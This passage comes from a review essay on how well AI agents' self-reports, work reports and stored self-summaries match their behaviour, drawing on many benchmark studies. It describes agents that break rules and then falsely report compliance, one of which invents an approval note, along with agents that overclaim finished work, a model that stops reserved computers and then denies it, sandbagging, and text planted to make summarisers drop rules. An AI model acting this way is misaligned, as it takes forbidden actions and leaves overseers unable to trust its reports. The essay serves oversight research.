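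Watching a model in similar situations could not easily replace asking it. Blandfort and Pawar ran each model through newly written scenarios of the same kind, and its behaviour there predicted its measured rates only weakly, at +0.14 on average. The exception was the blackmail evaluation, at +0.56, where asking the model worked poorly. The supplier agent's manager would therefore need test orders that closely resemble the real ones.

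### Stated habits and values against observed ones

Everyday habits might be easier to report than misconduct, since a model has less reason to deny them. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 18 models carried out 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, with tools and a simulated user. Each model did every task three times. Another model labelled each run on 23 habits, including whether the agent asks questions before answering, whether it states its assumptions, and how it handles conflicting user requirements.

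The habits were fairly stable. When the researchers built two profiles of each model, each from a different half of the tasks, they could match a model's two profiles about 90% of the time. They then gave 14 of the models a multiple-choice question about each habit, repeated ten times with the options shuffled. The models' most frequent answer matched their most common behaviour on 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random choice. GPT-5.6 Terra did best at 69.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst at 34.8%.

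Random choice is an easy baseline to beat, however, because the models' profiles were alike, with an average similarity of 0.80 on a scale where 1 means identical. Always predicting the most common behaviour among the other models might be as accurate as the self-reports, but Song and colleagues did not test this. The supplier agent's account of whether it checks an ambiguous specification before ordering is therefore better than a random guess, but it may be no more accurate than a guess based on what other models usually do.

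Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, made the same comparison for models' advice. They turned each statement from a set of psychological questionnaires into a general rule about advising, such as recommending that people who are upset with someone try to see that person's side. They then generated realistic dilemmas from each rule, each with two possible actions, and three people checked that every dilemma fitted its rule. Twenty-five models rated their agreement with the rules and, separately, gave advice on the dilemmas.

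All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The researchers used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, because a cautious adviser might reasonably recommend quick action when it is plainly right. The size of the gap means little, because the midpoint of a rating scale doesn't correspond to acting impulsively half the time. The self-ratings also often failed to predict which models would be more impulsive than others, which is stronger evidence that they are inaccurate.

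### What questionnaires miss

Much of the research on models' self-reports uses personality questionnaires written for people. Song and colleagues object that a trait score doesn't show what an agent will do. An agent with a high score for openness, for example, might explore several options, look for more information or settle on one approach early. Similarly, the statement "I value honesty" doesn't specify what the agent will do when a supplier asks about a competing bid.

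Models' questionnaire answers are also only weakly linked to their behaviour. Jung (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, reports that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality did not match models' behaviour in later tasks, and that some were negatively correlated with it. *The Personality Illusion* reports that instructing a model to adopt a persona changes its reported traits as intended but has little or inconsistent effect on its behaviour. An edit to an identity file could likewise change how an agent describes itself without changing how it buys parts.

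Questionnaires designed for humans might measure the wrong traits in language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, tested this by building a 300-item questionnaire around the ways language models behave and giving it to 25 models. It did not predict their behaviour either.

The problem may be more that the questions are too general. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared broad personality questions with questions about a specific act, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a card game. They ran 11 models under 54 combinations of settings and instructions, and checked whether a model behaved more cautiously when it had reported more caution.

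When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions predicted behaviour with an average correlation of 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is similar to what researchers find in people. The best correlation for broad personality traits on any of these tasks was about 0.07. For implicit bias, the correlation for the specific questions was −0.59, meaning that models reporting a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers.

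Part of this agreement came from the shared conversation, where the model could read what it had said and act accordingly. In separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty and implicit bias. An agent that loads its identity file every session is much like the model in the shared conversation, so its behaviour may match the file only while the file is in its context.

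### How the form of the question changes the gap

The measured gap between stated and revealed values depends heavily on which answers a model is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and justice. The stated rankings came from asking each model to choose between two values in the abstract. The researchers inferred the revealed rankings from each model's choices between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas.

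When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, the match between the rankings varied widely. It improved markedly when the models could answer "depends" or "equal preference" while stating their values, and those answers were ignored in the ranking. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This method keeps only the comparisons in which the model picks a side, while a forced choice records weak and strong preferences alike.

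When the dilemmas allowed the same neutral answers, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models. These models declined to choose so often that too few decisions remained to rank their values reliably. The same model can therefore look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers a researcher allows, so a single figure for the gap is hard to interpret without knowing how the question was asked.

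When models could give a neutral answer instead of ranking two values, they did so in at least 48% of comparisons, and some did so every time. If the supplier agent has no fixed order between honesty and loyalty to its employer, a ranking in its identity file will be misleading even if the agent holds every value in it. The file would be more accurate if it described when the agent usually puts one value ahead of the other.

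Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt to see whether its choices would follow it. A few models moved closer to their rankings, but many moved further away, including all the Claude models. The researchers cite earlier work by Liu and colleagues, in which this kind of prompt helped much more with three values than with six. A long ranking of values may therefore be a poor guide for an agent as well as a poor description of it.

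Blandfort and Pawar found a smaller effect of the same kind. They described two situations and asked the model which one it was more likely to misbehave in, instead of asking for a rate. The average correlation was +0.22, compared with +0.04 for plain self-report. The comparison avoids the flat denials because a model can pick the riskier situation without admitting to a particular rate. The manager could ask whether the agent is more likely to overstate a supplier's reliability on urgent orders or on routine ones.

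### Preferences that do predict behaviour

The strongest positive evidence comes from *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers asked five models which entity they preferred in every possible pair from a list of 72. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked the models which of the two entities to donate to. The models had no instructions to act on their preferences.

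The preferences predicted the advice almost perfectly, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. They also predicted how the models would divide a hypothetical $100,000 (0.80 to 0.91). All five models refused to advise more often when the question involved entities they liked less (0.57 to 0.83). The advice can't simply repeat an earlier answer in the same conversation. For this kind of decision, a manager could learn a lot from the agent's stated preferences.

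The preferences had much less influence on how well the models did their tasks. The researchers gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would send money to one of the entities. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear pattern. Even for the model with the clearest effect, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. On longer tasks with tools, preferences had no detectable effect, although the experiment was too small to detect a modest one. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* similarly reports that preferences had little effect on effort, even though rankings fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94% of their further choices of the same kind.

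The advice was also very close to the original question, since a model that prefers A to B and then recommends A has made nearly the same comparison twice. Slama and colleagues did not check whether one model's preferences would predict another's advice. Their result therefore shows that a model's stated preferences help predict its advice, but not that they do so better than another model's preferences would.

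Models also gave doubtful reasons for some refusals. On the reading questions, they sometimes said that helping would be cheating, even when the pattern of their refusals suggested that they disliked the recipient. A model's stated preferences may therefore be a better guide to its behaviour than the reasons it gives for that behaviour.

### Why single explanations look better than general accounts

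Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of single answers help a reader predict other answers, while Blandfort and Pawar found that models' general accounts of themselves are barely informative. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies tested different predictions against different baselines.

| Study | What the text has to predict | Where the prediction comes from | What it has to beat | Result |
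|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | The answer to one similar question | The model's explanation of an answer it has just given | An explanation from another model that gave the same answer | Ahead by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Rates of behaviour across conditions | The model's forecast about itself, from the exact items | The same forecast about AI agents in general | +0.24 against +0.28 |
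| Slama and colleagues | Which of two entities the model recommends | Which of the two it says it prefers | No relationship | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Song and colleagues | The most common behaviour for each of 23 habits | A multiple-choice self-report | Random choice | 50.9% against 33.3% |

The choice of baseline explains much of the difference. The explanations that Mayne and colleagues studied appear useful when compared with no explanation, but explanations from another model were nearly as useful. In both studies, any capable model that saw the same question could have provided most of the useful information. The studies differ on whether the model's own explanation adds a little more information or none that the tests could detect.

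The accuracy of a model's self-report probably also depends on how much behaviour it covers. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict features of their own next response, such as its second word. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on new prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its general self-reports and its behaviour rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. The other three models showed much the same pattern, so a model can evidently learn to predict its next response without learning to describe its general behaviour more accurately.

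The researchers offer a hypothesis to explain this. While a model processes a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about the response it is about to give, and training can teach the model to report that information. But its activity during a single prompt may not represent how often it lies across a hundred situations. Plunkett and colleagues' results fit this hypothesis poorly, because their models reported weights that summarise many choices. However, each character's weights covered only one narrow kind of choice, so they were still far more specific than "I value honesty".

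Breadth cannot be the whole explanation either, because in the test with exact items the models made a separate forecast for each item and still showed no clear advantage over the generic question. These models were also predicting answers they had not yet given, whereas Mayne and colleagues' models were explaining answers they had already given. Having models answer each item before making their forecast could test whether this difference matters. Nobody has yet run both kinds of test on the same models with the same outside comparisons.

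A long-running agent has a record of what it has done, which most of these tests did not provide. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own past results, the forecasts improved from +0.04 to +0.19. But another model reading the same results reached +0.28, and models used their own records no better than they used other models' records. The improvement came from the record, so an agent that keeps an accurate log could describe itself better than these models did, and a second model with access to the log could probably describe it just as well.

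## How accurately agents report what they did

Much of what a long-running agent reads about its past is text it wrote itself rather than a log. After an order, the supplier agent may note, "I compared all five bids and chose the safest firm." Three months later, it may conclude from many such notes that it puts safety first. If the notes are wrong, its self-summary will be false even if it reads them carefully.

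An agent's report of what it did is easier to check than its account of its values, because the software that runs the agent usually keeps its own log of every command and file. Comparing the report with that log can reveal three kinds of error. An omission leaves out something the reader needed to know, such as the fact that the agent never opened two of the bids. An unsupported inference presents a conclusion as established when it isn't, as when the agent calls a firm's safety record clean after checking a single year. A false statement contradicts the log, as when the agent claims to have read a bid it never opened.

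Agents that keep memories and identity files sometimes misreport what they did. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues had twenty researchers spend two weeks testing six OpenClaw agents that could edit all their own files. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task, but the state of the system contradicted the report. The study was meant to show that such failures happen and did not estimate how often.

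### Reports after breaking a rule

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when a rule prevents them from finishing a job. In each of its 97 scenarios, set in seven fictional organisations, a user assigns a task and leaves. The agent can complete the task only by interfering with something a rule protects, such as a payment that still lacks a second signature. An agent that follows the rule has to stop short and report back. In the persistent runs, the agent has instructions not to stop until it has finished, and the software sends it back to work up to six times if it stops early.

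A program checked the tool logs and the final state of the system to determine whether an agent had broken the rule, so the verdict did not depend on anything the agent wrote. When the rule was in an internal document, persistence raised the average violation rate of 12 open models from 32.2% to 43.6%. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then sorted the final reports from 178 violations into five types. In each case, the model that broke the rule had followed it on the same task without persistence.

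| What the final report does | Reports | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the agent complied | 60 | False statement |
| Describes the action but does not call it a violation | 49 | Omission |
| Discloses the violation and justifies it | 43 | None |
| Discloses the violation | 24 | None |
| Leaves the violation out | 2 | Omission |

Only 67 of the 178 reports, or 38%, disclosed the violation. One agent sent a public status update to 6,412 email subscribers without the required approval, then reported that the update was still a draft. Another released a research payment that had only one of the two required signatures, using an option meant for re-sending payments that a bank had returned. The agent had noted that restriction before it paid, but its report said it had followed the documentation.

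Few of the violations happened because the agent didn't know the rule. In 87 of the 98 judged cases where the rule was in a document, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before acting. However, Sonnet classified 37 of the 178 violations as test runs or mistakes, so some agents may not have known they had done anything wrong when they wrote their reports.

The rate of false claims varied widely between models. Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed compliance in 12 of 20 reports and Muse Glimmer 30B in 12 of 19. Qwen 3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 never did, but they broke so few rules that Sonnet had only 10, 5 and 1 of their reports to judge, respectively. A model that made false claims in a quarter of its reports would still produce five in a row without one about 24% of the time.

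Models that broke more rules tended to disclose less. The six with the most violations disclosed them in 1 to 9 of their 19 or 20 reports, while each of the other six disclosed most of theirs. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar pattern across 44 model versions facing tests that conflicted with their instructions. The more often a version cheated, the less often its reports mentioned the conflict (rank correlation −0.74). A keyword search found mentions of the conflict in 72.8% of reports from honest runs and 18.5% of reports from runs with cheating. Correcting for disclosures the search had missed narrowed the gap, to about 83% and 51%.

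In one Unfinished-Bench run, the false statement also entered the organisation's records. A financial return needed the finance chief's signature, so the agent added a note claiming that he had approved it by email. It submitted the return and repeated the claim in its final report. Comparing the report with the note would not expose the false claim, because the agent wrote both. If the supplier agent did this, its manager would have to check the software's log or ask the finance chief.

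### Claims of finished work

Agents also misreport their work when no rule restricts them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five file-review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service, and asked the agents to report how they had scoped their reviews. The files for each job fitted into every model's context. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file uncovered in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

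In their reports on these incomplete reviews, agents falsely claimed full coverage in 52.8% of cases, did not mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. The kind of error depended on the model. Grok-4.6 had the lowest rate of false claims, at 9.8%, but did not mention the gap in another 65.9% of its incomplete reviews. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 59.0% and never simply omitted the gap. An overseer who counted only false claims would therefore rank Grok-4.6 as more honest than Claude Opus 5, although Grok-4.6's reports were misleading more often.

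Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the job to other agents increased the share of complete reviews. But when a delegated review was still incomplete, the final report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

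The 67.9% figure probably doesn't apply to ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding after simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined real conversations between software developers and their agents. They checked 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions against the logs and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.2% of the reports.

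To learn what kinds of mistakes agents make, Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. Overstated success accounted for 69.3%. Most of the rest were misreported observations, faulty technical explanations, or work credited to the wrong file or version. The set includes only errors that users noticed, and a fix that doesn't work is easier to notice than a wrong count. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all inaccurate claims.

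In most of these errors, the agent had done some real work and then claimed a result that the work didn't establish. For example, one agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client and assured the user that it would start normally in the real program, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Another agent reported that a new fix was running and healthy, but the health check it relied on had tested an older version.

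Some errors also reached stored notes. One agent added four tasks to a list of six and reported a total of 14. After the user questioned the number, the agent had to correct it in the project's status file too. If nobody had asked, a later session could have read the wrong total as fact.

Another model can do much of the checking if it has the log. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a procedure based on the error types they had found, and it caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims in the random sample. About 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7%.

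### Reports that follow the plan

A coding agent often writes a plan before it starts, so researchers can compare the plan with the log and the agent's report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, did this for 5,851 sessions from the collection that Yang and colleagues also used. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions.

Much of this omission is unavoidable. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover no more than 7% of such a session, even if one of them accurately summed up twenty edits. The figure therefore mainly reflects how short the reports are. Reports were only slightly less complete in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a short report was also a poor warning sign.

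What agents report after abandoning a plan is more revealing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the steps in each text into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated a repair index:

repair = C(report, plan) − C(report, log)

Here C is the share of the report's steps that also appear, in the same order, in the other text. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It does only the first two but reports all three. The plan contains all three reported steps and the log contains two, so the index is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to the work.

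The median index across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as the work departed further from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Reports were closer to the log when agents had followed their plans, and closer to the plan when agents had departed furthest from it.

Some of this relationship may result from how the index is calculated. If a log contains only one or two types of action, it will match both the plan and the report poorly, whatever the agent based its report on. The researchers controlled for the length of the three texts, but this doesn't remove the problem. The index also compares only types of step, so it can't show that any particular report was false.

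If the drift is real, the agent is mistakenly inferring what it did from what it meant to do. A self-summary built on such reports would describe the agent's intentions. The supplier agent might plan to check every bidder's accident record, skip most of the checks under a deadline, and still report that it had compared the bidders on safety.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a model judge whether the log supported individual claims, and then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims, but the human coder accepted only 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. A manager who uses a model to check reports should first check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

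### Whether the agent had the facts

An agent that misreads a file may write a false report in good faith. To separate ignorance from misreporting, *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) uses pairs of tasks that differ in one fact, such as whether the agent may shut down a certain group of computers. It calls a violation informed if the agent had read this fact before acting. A judge model then compares the agent's report with the log.

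They also trained a simple classifier to read the deciding fact from the model's internal activity at the moment of the violation. The last column of this table gives their index of how well it did, where higher values mean the fact was easier to read.

| Model | Violations after reading the fact | False reports after an informed violation | Knowledge index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 13% | 5% | 0.69 |
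| gpt-oss-20b | 5% | 7% | 0.03 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3% | 71% | 0.94 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2% | 46% | 0.81 |

The two models that misreported most also represented the fact most clearly in their internal activity, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for their misreporting. But four models are too few to establish a general link.

All four models were also tested in Unfinished-Bench, with very different results. Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed compliance in 12 of 20 reports in Unfinished-Bench but rarely misreported in these tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B made no false claims in 10 Unfinished-Bench reports but misreported nearly half of its informed violations in these tasks. A manager therefore can't assume that a model that reports honestly on one kind of work will do so on another. The models that broke more rules in these tasks also didn't misreport more often.

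In one run, Muse read that another team had reserved a group of computers and that nobody was allowed to stop them. Muse stopped them anyway and noted in its reasoning that it had done so without permission. It then asked for permission as if it had not yet acted, and reported that it had not stopped them.

Three models committed 1,081 informed violations. They gave false reports after 70% of those that involved a late request like this and after 8% of the others. Much of that difference comes from Muse, which often made late requests and misreported about 70% of the time whether or not it had made one. Gemma 4 and gpt-oss rarely made late requests, but they were 11 to 23 times as likely to misreport when they did.

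Forgetting doesn't explain most of these false reports either. When researchers showed agents the true log just before the agents wrote their reports, the rate of false reports after late requests fell only from 80% to 71%. The judge may also have missed some false reports. An independent annotator blindly checked 19 reports that the judge had labelled candid and found that nine were false.

The researchers also tried to predict false reports from a model's internal activity just before it wrote them. They scored each method by how often it ranked a run that ended in a false report above one that did not, where 0.5 is chance. In ordinary runs, internal activity scored 0.67 and a classifier trained on what the agent had read and written scored 0.76, so an overseer could do at least as well by analysing the text. When the instructions told agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning,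 internal activity scored 0.81, compared with 0.65 for a model that monitored the reasoning.

The agents made these false reports even though they had the relevant facts. It is less clear that they misreported on purpose, with the reader's reaction in mind. A model might instead have learned that an action usually doesn't happen after a request for it is denied, and reported the usual outcome.

### Training models to confess

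Developers have tried to train agents to admit failures in their ordinary reports. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful, and that it then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after this change, but their reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews.

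Another approach is to put the admission in a separate text. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed them and notes any doubts. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep its reward for the answer and earn another for admitting what it did.

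*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training models to confess their failures should work because an honest admission is easier to produce and verify than an elaborate lie. OpenAI tested the idea with a writing task that required sentences of exactly 12 or 18 words and a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. Although the same judge scored the confessions, they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

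Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this rate as a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If the model broke its instructions in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. According to OpenAI, almost all these failures occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. If so, the model omitted or falsely denied violations out of ignorance, which an incentive to be honest can't fix.

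Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made the model much more likely to admit bad behaviour, but results appeared to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, where the model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. These confessions were accurate about the model's conduct but omitted its motive, which a summary of values is supposed to describe.

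Other results and objections also suggest limits:

- Barak and colleagues found that a monitor given confessions often did worse than one given the reasoning trace at detecting influences such as hints, although confessions helped in some tests. They also note that a model may answer honestly only the questions its developers thought to ask.
- A critic argues in *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that a confession of "this is fine" is as hard to verify as the answer itself.
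- The Center for AI Safety, in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, warns that developers who use confessions to train away bad behaviour may end up selecting for dishonest models as well as well-behaved ones.

Asking for a separate account may not be enough. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) describes a test in which a model without special training filled in a structured self-report alongside its answer, and the report mirrored the answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) goes further than confession training by putting the honest reporter in an adapter that is switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change how the main model behaves.

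Models can also invent confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model with no planted misbehaviour that confessed to specific, harmful-sounding goals when asked directly. The wording of the question largely determined the details of the confession.

Barak and colleagues do not yet know whether a model writes more accurate confessions about its own work than about another model's. If both are equally accurate, a second model could write the supplier agent's confession from that agent's log.

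## What happens when a self-summary is stored, shortened and read back

Suppose that in March the supplier agent writes, "I put safety first, and I don't buy from firms with an open safety violation." The sentence may already be false, since agents often misreport what they have done. Even if it is true, its wording may change. The software will compact the history that contains it, perhaps several times a week. If the agent saves the sentence to its identity file, it will read it in every session and occasionally rewrite it. By September, the sentence may have lost its second half or gained a claim that nobody made. If it was false in March, it may also have become true because reading it repeatedly changed how the agent behaves.

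No published experiment follows a statement about an agent's values through all three steps of being stored, shortened and read back. Researchers have studied the steps separately. They know most about shortening, called compaction, where they have mainly tracked rules and facts about the task.

### What compaction drops

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still obey a rule after compaction. The agent first receives the rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. It then does a long stretch of harmless work, the software compacts the history, and a user asks for something the rule forbids. A program inspects the agent's next action, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent says about itself.

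Seven models did nine such tasks three times each, for 189 runs per condition. With the full history in context, no model broke a rule. After a single compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

The loss of the rule explains the violations. Chen sorted 405 compacted histories from five of the models by whether they still contained the rule. The agents broke it in none of the 90 that did and in 38% of the 315 that did not. Some of these histories contained text planted to make the summariser drop the rule, and any agent that reads outside material can be tampered with in this way. In a more direct test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when working from a summary without it, and never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

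GLM-5.1's good record depended on its summaries. On the five tasks where models are most vulnerable, it broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4's. There were only 15 runs of each kind, but the gap is large. If the supplier agent's software uses a second model to write summaries, the manager has to trust that model too.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for norms that models learn in training, such as not disclosing someone's social security number. If self-summaries fare the same way, compaction would do more damage to the part of the supplier agent's sentence about open violations than to "I put safety first", which any AI assistant could write again without a record. The part about open violations is specific to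 this agent, which has no way to reconstruct it once it is gone. Repeated compaction would then make a self-summary more generic by removing the part that was useful to the manager.

Chen deliberately set tight word limits, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for ordinary products. The share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% with a 300-word limit to 23% with a 15-word limit. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

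In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real work sessions between software developers and coding agents. They extracted 269 constraints that the developers had stated before a compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second judge model.

| What the developer had specified | Share dropped |
|---|---|
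| What to build | 6.2% |
| How the agent should work | 35.9% |
| What the agent should leave alone | 36.8% |

Salle and colleagues suggest that the summarising model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that the task can continue without a rule about conduct, though perhaps not correctly. An agent that forgets what it is building can also check its files, but instructions about how to behave often exist only in the conversation. A statement of values is more like these instructions than like details of the task.

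They also tracked three anti-cheating rules through long programming tasks. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints to be kept. A model writes each summary from the previous one, so a rule that drops out once stays out. The number of missing rules varied a lot between models, with summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73 on average and those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51.

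These losses may not show in the agent's results. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting much more often made little difference to task scores. A manager who checks whether the right parts arrive on time could see a perfect record from an agent that has lost its rule about violations. But Salle and colleagues did not measure whether the developers' agents later broke the instructions they had lost. In the programming tasks, cheating began before the first compaction, so forgetting the rules can't have started it.

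Storing the sentence outside the conversation protects it. In Chen's tests, compaction did no harm when the rule was in the system message, which the software leaves intact, but violations rose by 45 points when the rule reached the agent as a memory entry. Reinserting the exact words after every compaction took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero. An identity file loaded into the system prompt works in much the same way, but it also preserves any false sentences it contains.

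### What compaction adds

A summary also contains things that never happened. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 prompts that agent software uses to request summaries. Of these, 21 ask for a record of events and also for decisions or next steps, which the summarising model has to work out for itself. They then examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote with OpenClaw's prompt during everyday tasks in simulated apps, using another model to check whether each entry had a source in the apps' output or in the previous summary.

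Almost all the exact details, such as names and numbers, had a source, but 21.0% of the recorded decisions, 67.7% of the to-do items and 86.1% of the supposedly pending user requests did not. These percentages are upper limits, because the checking model tended to miss sources that existed.

After compaction, the agent can't tell which entries are records and which are guesses. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Only four of those entries were supported by any output, while three contradicted the output and 22 had no support. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. In the summary, this became a to-do item to send the list of films, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes.

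The 35 runs came from only ten scenarios, so they are not 35 independent cases. Min and Chen also started from failures, so they can't tell how often agents follow invented entries without harm. Their deletion test is better evidence that the entries matter. When they deleted the unsupported entries, the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1% to 8.9%, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

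Fifteen of the 29 failures began with a summary that changed the meaning of the user's request. The supplier agent's "I don't buy from firms with an open safety violation" could similarly become "I check for open safety violations before buying," which sounds like the same policy but allows the purchase.

Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-do items in one summary reappeared in the next, but the model invented new ones to replace those it dropped. An invented claim about the agent's values might disappear just as quickly, but if the agent first copies it into its identity file, it will return in every session until somebody removes it.

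### Why later behaviour is not an independent check

A manager can't catch a bad summary by watching what the agent does next, as Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Slipstream*. Once the summary has replaced the history, the agent bases every later step on it, so if the summary is wrong, the later steps will be consistent with the mistake.

In one example, a coding agent had to remove a function from one file and leave it in another. The summary recorded the task as removing the function everywhere, so the agent did that and the program broke. Each step made sense given the summary, so nothing looked wrong until the tests failed. About 90% of the failures studied involved something the summary had left out. These are even harder to notice because an omission contradicts nothing.

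Suppose the supplier agent's summary loses the rule against buying from firms with open violations. The agent then buys from such a firm because the price is good. Later it reviews its recent orders and writes, "I weigh safety against price." The summary, the purchase and the self-description now all agree, but that is because the last two came from the first. To find the error, the manager would need the original history or some behaviour that the summary had not influenced.

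The researchers get such behaviour by letting the agent continue from its full history while a model writes the summary in parallel. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains what the agent needed for its next few steps. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points on coding and web research. The check works because most errors appear early, with 88% of those on coding tasks appearing within three steps. An error about values could take much longer to appear, since the supplier agent might go a month without a bid from a firm with an open violation.

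Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, made a similar comparison with one real coding session. The user wanted text copied from a terminal program to come out clean. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, worked out in its reasoning that it could intercept the program's copy function and decided to do so. After a compaction, it told the user that this was impossible and built a workaround.

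Woolford and Suzuki repeatedly restarted the session from just before the compaction. The agent kept to its decision in all 15 runs without compaction and in 13 of 35 with an ordinary summary written by the model. It did so in 24 of 35 with their own method, which keeps the agent's visible words in their original order and lets it look up the rest. They also gave the session to GPT-6.1 Terra, which kept to the decision in none of 20 runs with the ordinary summary and in 14 of 20 with a version of their method that could not recover the earlier reasoning.

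The summarising model never saw the reasoning behind the agent's decision. In 26 of the 35 summaries for Qwen, the model stated flatly that an extension could not intercept the copy function, the opposite of what the agent had concluded. Several agents then treated this claim as their own discovery. One wrote, "I confirmed earlier there's no public API to intercept copySelection." Agents questioned some claims in their summaries, but almost always ones they could settle with a quick test.

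This is a single case, and the false statement may have done less damage than it seems, because the Qwen agents that read the most negative summaries were not clearly more likely to give up. The missing decision probably mattered more. As Woolford and Suzuki put it, an agent after compaction has to infer what it intended from the record of what it said and did, much as an observer would.

### False records of a model's own choices

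An agent that reads a false note about itself might notice the error. The choice-blindness experiments, in which people often defended choices they had not made, suggest a way to test this. Wu ran a version on 15 language models. Each model compared 200 pairs of chatbot answers, picking the better answer in each pair and giving its reasons. After each choice, the experimenter falsely told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger.

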